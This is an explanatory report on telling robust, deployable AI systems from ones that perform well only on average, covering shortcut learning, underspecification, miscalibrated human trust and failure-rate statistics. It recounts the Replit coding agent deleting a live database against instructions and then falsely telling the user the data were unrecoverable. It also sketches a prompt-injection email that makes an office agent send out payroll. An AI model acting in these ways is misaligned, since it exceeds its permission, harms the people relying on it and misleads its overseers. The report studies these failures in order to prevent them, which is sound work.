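# Telling a robust AI system from one that performs well only on average, and deployable AI from aspirational AI

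## What robust, reliable, safe and secure mean

Developers usually summarize an artificial intelligence (AI) system's performance as its success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. Engineers in older fields such as aviation and nuclear power also ask whether a machine that people will depend on keeps working when conditions change, how long it runs between failures, how much damage a failure does, and whether somebody could make it fail on purpose. The usual words for these properties are robustness, reliability, safety and security, but people who write about AI use all four in conflicting ways. The properties matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools over several steps, because an agent's mistake changes something in the world. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI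 assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Two systems that succeed 90% of the time

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, face 100 kinds of task that come up equally often. System A always succeeds on 90 kinds and always fails on the other 10. System B succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. Both have an overall success rate of 90%. On a test with one task of each kind, A would get exactly 90 right and B about 90, so a league table would rank them as roughly equal.

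Now suppose a company finds out which 10 kinds of task A fails at. It can give those to its staff and the rest to A. Out of 1,000 tasks, A then handles 900 and gets them all right, and people do the other 100. This doesn't help with B. Whichever 10 kinds the company takes away, B still gets about 90 of the remaining 900 tasks wrong, and those errors are unmarked and scattered across every kind of work it does. Someone would have to check all 900 tasks to find them, and in many jobs checking a task takes nearly as much work as doing it.

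Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy. Below that, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can identify and then either fix or keep the model from attempting, while another with the same score fails on different tasks each time it runs.

The example makes A look a little too good. Somebody has to recognise the 10 bad kinds before A starts work on them, tasks of a 101st kind will eventually arrive, and no real system always succeeds. If the 10 kinds are the ones the company most wanted done, A isn't worth much either.

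Users can sometimes make B more reliable. If its failures are random from one run to the next and its answers are easy to compare (approve or deny, for example), running it three times and taking the majority answer raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%. This doesn't help if each run does something irreversible. B's failures may also have a cause that nobody has noticed. For example, it may fail on every request above a certain length, and one request in ten may be that long. A user who discovers this can sort the tasks by length, which makes B effectively the same as A. So part of the difference between the two systems is what their users know about them.

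### The terms

The average success rate is the share of test tasks that a system gets right, with every task and failure weighted equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both score 80%. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to correct. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild.

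Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that a claim about a system covers. For example, "It answers customers correctly" means little until we know which customers, languages and products the claim covers, and which databases the system can search.

Reliability means performing the intended function, at a stated failure rate, under stated conditions and over a stated period. This is close to the definition used in older engineering fields. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it, in an international standard's wording, as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Nobody can promise that a system that learned its behaviour from data will run without failure, so the definition here includes a failure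 rate. The period matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with use. A system that gets 99% of tasks right, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues raise a serious objection to applying this classical definition to AI agents. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and a bounded set of operating conditions. Agents meet none of these requirements, because they may reach the right result by an unsafe route, they may encounter any web page or instruction, and the software and data around them keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several aspects of behaviour and leave the formal definition for later. That seems right for agents in general. The objection matters less for a single job, since whoever wants it done can define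 failure, sample the actual requests, and list the tools the agent may use. These specifications will be imperfect and will need revision, but they make the classical definition usable again.

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or surroundings differ from those the system was built and tested on. The differences can be trivial to a person, such as a customer writing "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription", or a flight database returning its dates in another format. Robustness is relative to the system's own earlier performance, so a mediocre system can be very robust, for example if it gets 60% right both before and after the change.

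Safety means keeping the harm from a system's behaviour and failures within an acceptable limit. The definition includes behaviour because a system can do damage while completing its task. NIST describes safety as not endangering human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

Security means withstanding people who deliberately try to make the system fail or to misuse it. Desmond Higham, guest editor of a 2026 Royal Society theme issue on AI for safety-critical systems, describes a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being" whose pixels had been deliberately changed, too slightly for a human reader to notice. A state-of-the-art AI system read "not" as "now".

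### Where the sources disagree

Higham's summary of the theme issue defines these words differently. Safety means that an AI meets its functional requirements and so operates reliably. Security means withstanding disturbances, whether malicious or inadvertent, and robustness means adapting to changes in the surroundings or the training data. Safety in this sense is close to what the previous paragraphs called reliability, and security covers a smudge on a camera lens as well as a forged road sign. The definition of safety is weak because a system can meet every functional requirement and still hurt somebody if the people who wrote the requirements forgot to rule out some harm.

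Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob can tell if noise on the line has garbled the text. But an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The best argument for having two words is that protection that works well against accidents may be worthless against attacks. However, as Lin and colleagues point out, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use of AI under safety.

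*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguishes safety from security by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. This test and the test of intent mostly agree, but they give different answers about misuse. Suppose a fraudster has an intact chatbot write scam letters. By the test of intent, this is a security matter because he acts on purpose. By the other test, it looks more like a safety matter because he has broken into nothing and all the harm falls on third parties.

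Official practice leans towards the second answer. In the workshop slides *AI Incident Management*, NIST plans one stream of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction together. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering the same division for its main guide to incident response, because a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. NIST has also published slides on AI incidents that put misuse in a separate category from accidents and attacks.

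Of these terms, "robustness" varies most in meaning. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* says that AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and its explanatory text includes digital security risks among the conditions a robust system withstands. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for developers in UK defence, likewise treats resistance to attack as part of robustness, and robustness as part of reliability. The European Union's expert group on AI used the term more broadly still. According to a joint EU–US terminology document on NIST's site, the group required AI to be robust "both from a technical and social perspective", because even well-meant systems can cause harm.

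Then there are definitions that make robustness a part of safety. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes it to mean staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. The handbook entry *Safety and Robustness* ranks the two aims: under harsh conditions, deliberate manipulation included, a system must preserve safety first and its function only on that condition. Consider a delivery robot that switches itself off, harmlessly, on any street it doesn't recognise. It passes CSET's test. By the standard's definition that NIST quotes, which is about maintaining a level of performance, the robot fails badly, since its performance on a new street is zero. (NIST itself has it both ways, and adds that a robust system should also minimise harm in unexpected settings.)

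None of these usages is wrong. The OECD's broad wording suits a principle that governments have to agree on, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to do about a failed system. The rest of this report uses the narrower senses defined above and includes both attack and misuse under security.

The reason for dividing by intent is statistical. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker who finds a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times can trigger it every time. A record of past accidents can therefore help estimate future accidents if conditions stay similar, but it gives little idea of what an attacker could do. Misuse is grouped with attack because misusers also look for weak spots and keep trying. Some cases are borderline, such as bored users who goad a chatbot for amusement. Qi and colleagues trace the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay to such users.

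Safety needs a separate term from reliability because averages can hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their account of reliability and divide it into four dimensions: robustness, predictability, consistency (giving the same outcome when the same task is run again) and safety. But they exclude safety from their overall reliability score. If it were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look fine.

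### Having one property and lacking another

Suppose a hospital tool that proposes drug doses is right 98% of the time, whether the notes it reads are typed, dictated or badly abbreviated. The tool is very robust, but it is unsafe if the other 2% of its doses are tenfold overdoses and the pump accepts them without a nurse's approval.

A driverless shuttle that pulls over whenever its sensors disagree is safe, provided it stops somewhere sensible. But if it pulls over on every third trip, it is unreliable, and passengers will stop using it.

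An example from Rabanser and colleagues shows how a reliable system can be insecure. An airline's customer-service agent is supposed to verify each caller's identity, but it skips that step when a caller volunteers a booking reference. In the example, the caller is the account holder, so the agent makes the right change to the right booking. If every caller were honest, the agent could go on like this for years with a spotless record. But a stranger who guessed a reference could change someone else's flight.

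### How a security breach becomes a safety failure

Lin and colleagues give the simplest example, an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it. An attack on an agent involves more steps. Suppose an office agent reads incoming email and can send files. An attacker sends it an email containing hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. While summarising the email, the agent mistakes the hidden text for an order from its user and sends the payroll to a stranger. Up to the point where the agent obeys, this is a failure of security. The harm to the people on the payroll is a failure of safety, even though the agent may have taken only actions that it performs properly every day for its real user.

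Qi and colleagues describe this chain in general terms and add that a breach can lead to harm but doesn't always. If the office agent had lacked permission to send files, it would still have tried to follow the hidden instruction, but no harm would have resulted. They reason the same way about jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a chatbot out of its restrictions. A jailbreak shows that a restriction failed, even if the bomb-making advice it extracts is naive and impractical, as critics who dismiss jailbreaks have argued. The same weakness in a more capable model could matter a great deal.

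Safety and security also affect each other. An attacker can exploit a safety flaw that otherwise shows up only occasionally by accident, and an emergency shut-off protects nobody once an intruder can disable it. Some safety measures are still worth having even if an attacker can defeat them. Qi and colleagues note that training and filters that fail against determined attackers do reduce accidental harm, and they recommend judging such measures separately against accidents and attacks.

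### Deployable and aspirational

A capability is deployable when there is evidence that the system does a stated task at the required failure rate under real operating conditions. It is aspirational when someone has demonstrated it, or the system does it well on average, but that evidence is missing. Evidence is necessary because machine learning, as CSET points out, lacks guarantees like those engineers use to validate an aircraft's control system, so any confidence has to come from testing.

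Both labels describe a capability for one task, under one set of conditions, at one date. NIST similarly defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Its newer guidance goes further, with an August 2026 draft that has organisations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

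The same model can be deployable for one job and aspirational for another, because jobs differ in the failure rate they can tolerate. Suppose a model drafts replies to complaints, and nine drafts in ten are good. If a clerk reads each draft before it goes out, a bad one takes a minute of her time, and the company can deploy the model now. If the model sends its own replies, one customer in ten gets a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues use the same figure in arguing that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

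The date matters because evidence goes out of date. Once the company changes its returns policy, the supplier updates the model, and customers start sending photographs, last year's trial no longer describes the current system or its conditions. The label can also change for the better if someone runs the missing trial and the results are good.

An aspirational capability may work perfectly, but nobody can know that yet. Even when a capability is deployable, users should expect some failures, at the stated rate.

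Once the company knows which 10 kinds System A fails on, A is deployable for the other 90. It is neither deployable nor aspirational for those 10, since the company knows it fails on them every time. Whether B is deployable depends on the job. If the job allows at most one failure in a hundred, B is aspirational for all 100 kinds. If a failure does almost no harm, as when B suggests search terms that a user can ignore, one failure in ten may be acceptable, which would make B deployable as it stands.

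## Why developers are surprised by their own systems

The company with System A could sort its tasks only because somebody had found the 10 kinds on which A fails. Developers usually don't start out with such a list for their own systems, partly because of how machine learning works and partly because people judge a machine by the answers they happen to have seen.

### Nobody wrote the behaviour down

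In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If an airline's website charges £30 for a second bag, a line of code sets that fee, and a colleague can read it before the site goes live. The code may still have bugs, but when the site does something odd, someone can trace the problem to the instruction that caused it.

The developers of a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, write a training procedure rather than the rules the network follows. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The network's behaviour depends on all those numbers together, so a reviewer who reads them learns very little about what it will do with a given input. Developers accept this because they couldn't write the rules themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues,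 2020) points out that people mostly can't formalise the solution they want to a complex problem, so they have to estimate it from examples.

To find out which rule a network has learned, someone has to test it on inputs where the possible rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A person sees a cat, but standard image networks classify it as an elephant because they rely heavily on texture and make little use of overall shape. No developer chose this, and normal use would hardly ever have revealed it, because shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs.

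A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all its responses and approve them. A company can read a sample, but it has to guess at the rest.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star sat at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had relied on position and ignored shape.

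At least three rules fit the training pictures: sort by shape, sort by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Only the researchers knew they meant the first. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change.

A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned little about pneumonia, but it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the hospital alone was enough for a reasonably good guess.

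Developers miss shortcuts because of how they normally test. They collect one large set of data, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. This guards against a network that has only memorised its examples, but the metal token appears in the test scans as well, so the shortcut works there too and the test score is high. Animal researchers have made the same mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which rats see poorly.

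The stars and moons are a toy example, and a convolutional network can't take that shortcut because it looks for the same pattern everywhere in a picture. But a developer has to know about a shortcut before they can design a system that avoids it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data won't solve the problem either, because even very large collections contain systematic biases. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, and gathering more photographs won't change that.

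### Equal scores, different systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often don't make the same mistakes. This is surprising because, if grass is a good guide to cows in the training data, one would expect both networks to make the mistake of relying on it.

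A problem is underspecified when several different solutions satisfy all its conditions. For example, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10. Checking only the sum can't distinguish these solutions, even though x − y is 0 for the first and 8 for the second. Training a network is similarly underspecified when the procedure checks only the score on familiar data. Many different settings of the network's numbers give nearly the same score, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

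D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. On the usual test the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, most of the copies scored between about 15% and 25%, so a developer could easily have shipped a copy that did much worse on such pictures than another.

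The standard scores barely predicted which copies would do better on the altered pictures, so choosing the copy with the best score wouldn't have helped. The copies differed little when the researchers altered the brightness, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A larger classifier, first trained on a far bigger collection of images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, but its 30 copies still varied several times as much on those pictures as on the standard test.

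D'Amour and colleagues trained 10 copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). They then tested the copies on pictures from a type of camera that hadn't appeared in training. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of pictures didn't explain this. Two of the copies also had nearly the same calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could therefore have received a better or worse system depending on the seed, which has no medical significance.

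These are small models by current standards, but D'Amour and colleagues also found the effect in BERT, an early language model. Copies of BERT with almost equal accuracy differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. It is harder to say whether the effect is as large in today's language models, because training even a few extra copies of one is expensive. A developer who trains only one copy doesn't see how much other copies might have differed from it.

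### What people infer from a good answer

The causes of surprise described so far lie in the system, but people add to them. They can't ask a model every possible question, so they generalise from the few answers they have seen. We do this with each other all the time, as when we assume that somebody who can solve a hard equation can also add up a restaurant bill.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain why this can make a better model do worse in use. One model might answer only arithmetic questions correctly, while a second also answers multivariable calculus questions but fails at easier single-variable calculus. The second model is better. But a user who tries the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets 100% of that right. The same user sees the second solve a hard calculus problem and gives it all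 three subjects. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did. Participants revised their estimates more readily after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

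They then compared these beliefs with the performance of eight language models, using a score that depends on how much errors matter. Let b be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will get a question right. If it does, the person scores b. If it doesn't, the person scores α(1 − b), where α is the weight on spotting errors. A person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α) needs at least 50% confidence when α is 1 and at least 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

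At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. At 99% it came last with 0.379, behind Alpaca, a small model that scored 0.392. That gap is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model that stood in for the survey participants, so GPT-4's exact rank matters less than the loss of its lead when errors were more serious. In one striking mismatch, Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which football player ended up in which position after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

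The participants were members of the public who based each judgement on a single answer, whereas a developer sees thousands. But developers also have to decide which tests to run, and they presumably feel much the same temptation to skip the easy ones after a model has passed the hard ones.

### The *Nature* study of 32 models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the largest test of whether models fail where people expect them to. The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The oldest was a small version of GPT-3 from 2020, and the most capable was GPT-4, from 2023. Some were "raw" models, which had only their initial training on text. The researchers call the others "shaped-up", meaning developers had trained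 them further to follow instructions or to give answers people like.

The models faced five kinds of task, each with its own measure of difficulty:

| Task | Questions | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Naming the largest city within some distance of another | 2,341 | A less well-known city |
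| Multiple-choice science, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforming text, such as rescheduling an agenda | 730 | Longer text and more changes |

In a first survey, people judged how hard such questions were, and the researchers used the judgements to put all five tasks on one scale from 0 to 100. A question's score is the percentage of average people the participants would expect to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 different wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that didn't amount to an answer.

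Larger and shaped-up models got more questions right, and all the models did worse as questions got harder, so human ideas of difficulty did predict failure to some extent. But they didn't identify a range of questions on which the models were generally reliable. With few exceptions, the models made mistakes on even the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on them. The clearest exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. Overall, GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Most of these models resemble System B from the earlier example more than System A, even when one sorts their tasks by how hard they look.

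Newer models avoided answering far less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gives no usable answer to 60 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The average success rate has tripled, but the number of wrong answers has nearly doubled. Unlike a sensible person, the models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

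Much of the early models' avoidance was rambling text that didn't address the question, so calling them cautious would be too generous. Still, users can tell that something has gone wrong when the answer is gibberish, but not when it is a plausible, incorrect city.

The shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording than the raw ones, some of which could do easy sums only when the request took a particular form. But wording still affected the shaped-up models in some cases at every level of difficulty. Some wordings even worked well for hard questions and badly for easy ones, so a person who chooses a wording because it solved a hard problem may get worse answers to easy ones.

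People also miss many of the errors. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to mark each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, the participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. They were dependable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check quickly. On hard questions, they recognised the difficulty but still accepted many wrong answers. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more bad chemistry, but many people consult a chatbot about things they don't know well. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that people who trust a system more are less likely to catch its mistakes, so a better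 record can lead to less checking.

### What holds for newer models

The obvious objection is that these models are old. Outside experts were already raising it in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya Coll, a language researcher in Madrid, noted that the study left out OpenAI's o1 series, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. He manually tested o1-preview on examples from the paper that GPT-4 had failed and saw a significant improvement. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data in Catalonia, objected to some of the tasks. He said that anagrams, long sums and distances between cities are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks.

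In a separate online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the question of age with examples from o1-preview and three other models of 2024. The o1-preview model unscrambled "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it gave "mummy", which uses the wrong letters, instead of "yummy". The smaller o1-mini once worked for 103 seconds on a very hard question before giving a wrong answer. These examples show that such failures still occurred. But the dispute is about how often they occurred, and the examples can't establish that because the researchers picked them as illustrations. Haya Coll's trials point the other way but have the same weakness.

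Later tests of other tasks give a mixed picture of how easily failures can be predicted and caught. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that contemporary models scored close to perfect on multiple-choice questions, whether previously published or new. Their errors clustered in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved unsettled science, so a genetics teacher could learn to be wary of those questions. But models from different companies tended to give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model may not expose the mistake.

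Chatbots did much worse on open questions. In February 2025 researchers asked five public chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). Half the answers were somewhat or highly problematic, even though the questions had clear answers in the evidence (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). A patient could easily expect better from a chatbot that passes a medical examination.

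Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten leading models summarise scientific papers. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that, across almost 5,000 summaries, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, typically by stating a finding more broadly than the paper did. Another release on the work, *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025), adds that asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and that newer models did worse than older ones. Almost anyone writing instructions for such a system would have asked for accuracy and expected that to help.

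Newer models avoid many of the old failures, at least on questions with short, checkable answers. Plausible mistakes in longer answers were still common in 2025. The evidence is thinnest for the central claim of the *Nature* study, that models fail on questions people find easy while succeeding on hard ones. The genetics result is some evidence against it in one narrow subject, and the examples from 2024 are too selective to show whether it holds in others.

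### The Replit deletion

An agent can turn any of these misjudgements into damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no changes without his permission. By his account, it then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, and it told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back. He restored the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

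This could happen only because several assumptions failed. The most basic was that an instruction would reliably prevent an action. In ordinary software, a setting called "Make no changes" would block every change. In a language model, the same words are part of the input text, and they make some actions less likely without ruling any out.

Lemkin had also seen the agent do a lot of useful work, so he could reasonably have inferred that it would respect a simple request. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory session encourages more reliance, and severe failures are too rare to correct it in time. The paper presents no new data, but its argument fits this case well.

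Another assumption, that work on an application in development couldn't touch its live data, was false because the agent had access to that data and not only to a copy. No check outside the model could stop a destructive command once the model decided to run it. If the same model had only suggested the command in a chat window, Lemkin could have declined to run it.

The last assumption was that the agent could report accurately on what it had done. A user who believed its claim that the data were beyond recovery might have given up on them. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is only more text generated in answer to a question, so it doesn't establish why the model issued the command, and neither do the public accounts.

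### How much of this is poor testing?

A sceptical engineer could find the Replit story unsurprising. An unproven program deleted live data after somebody gave it the power to do so. Giving test software a separate database is old advice, and Replit followed it to fix the problem. On this view, much of the surprise at AI systems is surprise at the results of bad configuration and thin testing.

A single set of pictures with the stars and moons moved around was enough to expose the position shortcut, and scans from a new hospital exposed the one in the pneumonia model. Testers also skip basic precautions, such as repeating a test. *Beyond accuracy* describes a trial of twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. A developer who had run the test only once would have been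 surprised later by a failure that more runs would have revealed.

But D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 classifiers by the method the field regards as correct, and the results didn't distinguish them. They found the differences with extra tests, which someone had to think of. Pixelation, a new camera and an unfamiliar hospital are obvious things to test once one has read about them. Testing whether a request for accuracy makes summaries less accurate is much less obvious. Inexperience isn't a sufficient explanation either, since in 2026 several laboratories found that agents they were testing had acted on real outside systems.

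The sceptic is therefore closer to right about the damage than about the surprise. Better tests would have caught many of these failures in advance, but a developer can't test for every cue a model might have picked up. Limiting the damage doesn't require predicting those cues. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions and that the authority to carry them out stay elsewhere. In Lemkin's case, a database account without permission to delete anything would have been enough, whatever led the model to issue the command.

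## Deciding how rare failure must be, and how many tests would show it

A database account without permission to delete would have saved Lemkin's data. He would still have needed to know how often the agent got ordinary work wrong, and how many mistakes he could tolerate.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and documented evidence. If a company calls its agent "99% reliable" without defining failure, it can count a payment as a success even when the agent skipped an identity check. Pan and colleagues therefore want the definition to cover unacceptable ways of working as well as wrong results.

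### A claim about a refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. It is considering an AI agent that would read each request, look up the order, and then pay the refund, refuse it or pass the request to a member of staff. The shop could write its claim like this:

| Part of the claim | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Refusing a refund that the policy allows, paying one that it forbids, getting the amount somewhat wrong, or telling a customer a false rule |
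| Severe error | Losing tens of thousands of dollars at once, for example by paying $50,000 instead of $500.00 or by revealing customers' payment details |
| Operating conditions | Written requests in English about orders from the past year, under the current policy and with the current order database, including the Christmas rush and some dishonest customers |
| Evidence | Results on a random sample of real requests, checked by staff, and later the records of live use, all for one version of the model, its instructions and its tools |

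The list includes false rules because of cases like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, where an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Passing a difficult request to staff doesn't count as an error, and Pan and colleagues treat it as a success when a system detects that it can't support an answer and hands the case to a person. But the shop should record how often this happens, since an agent could avoid every error by passing on every request, which would save no work.

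### What the shop can afford

Each request that the agent handles saves the shop $4. An ordinary error costs $200 on average, counting the money, the staff time and the lost custom, and a severe one costs $50,000. If a is the share of requests that end in an ordinary error and b the share that end in a severe one, errors cost an average of 200a + 50,000b dollars per request. The agent is worth having only if

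200a + 50,000b < 4.

With no severe errors, the shop could tolerate an ordinary error rate of up to 2%. At a rate of 1%, ordinary errors cost $2 per request, which leaves $2 for severe ones. Dividing that $2 by the $50,000 cost of a severe error gives a limit of one severe error in 25,000 requests. At exactly those rates, the agent would save $40,000 a month but lose $20,000 of it on 100 ordinary errors. Severe errors, at one every two and a half months, would take the other $20,000 on average. The shop would only break even, so it would need lower error rates to come out ahead.

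Pan and colleagues generalize this calculation, treating risk as roughly the probability of a violation times its average severity. They warn that the average is hard to estimate because most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. At the break-even rates, about one error in 250 is severe. If the shop examined the first 100 errors, it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no severe ones. In that case, it would estimate the average cost of an error at $200, when the true figure is about $400.

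The formula also leaves out the money a customer loses when wrongly refused a refund, unless the shop decides to include it. And it treats a $50,000 loss as equivalent to 250 small ones, but a shop with $30,000 in the bank would go out of business before it could collect the savings.

### The rule of three

If the shop tests the agent on n independent requests and its true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% error rate gets through 100 tests without a mistake about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence of a lower rate.

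To get stronger evidence, the shop can ask which error rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were any higher, there would be a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests. The probability that the rate is below 3/n is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test. To show an ordinary error rate below 1%, the shop needs about 300 clean tests.

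Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial and to subgroups of patients. It also applies to subgroups of the refund agent's requests. If only 30 of the 300 test requests involve a foreign currency, and the agent gets all 30 right, its error rate on such requests could still be about 10%.

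*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to the prompt sets developers use to test models for harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still give one 0.57% of the time. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, and the largest of the eight sets reviewed had 2,100. These limits apply to prompts that testers choose to provoke harmful answers, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users would get one.

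Real tests usually turn up some failures, and even a few make a large difference:

| Failures in 300 tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% with that many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |

Two failures in 300 is an observed rate of 0.67%, but an agent with a true rate of 2.1% would do that well or better one time in twenty. An ordinary error rate of 2% uses up the whole saving, so the shop couldn't yet be confident that the agent would pay for itself.

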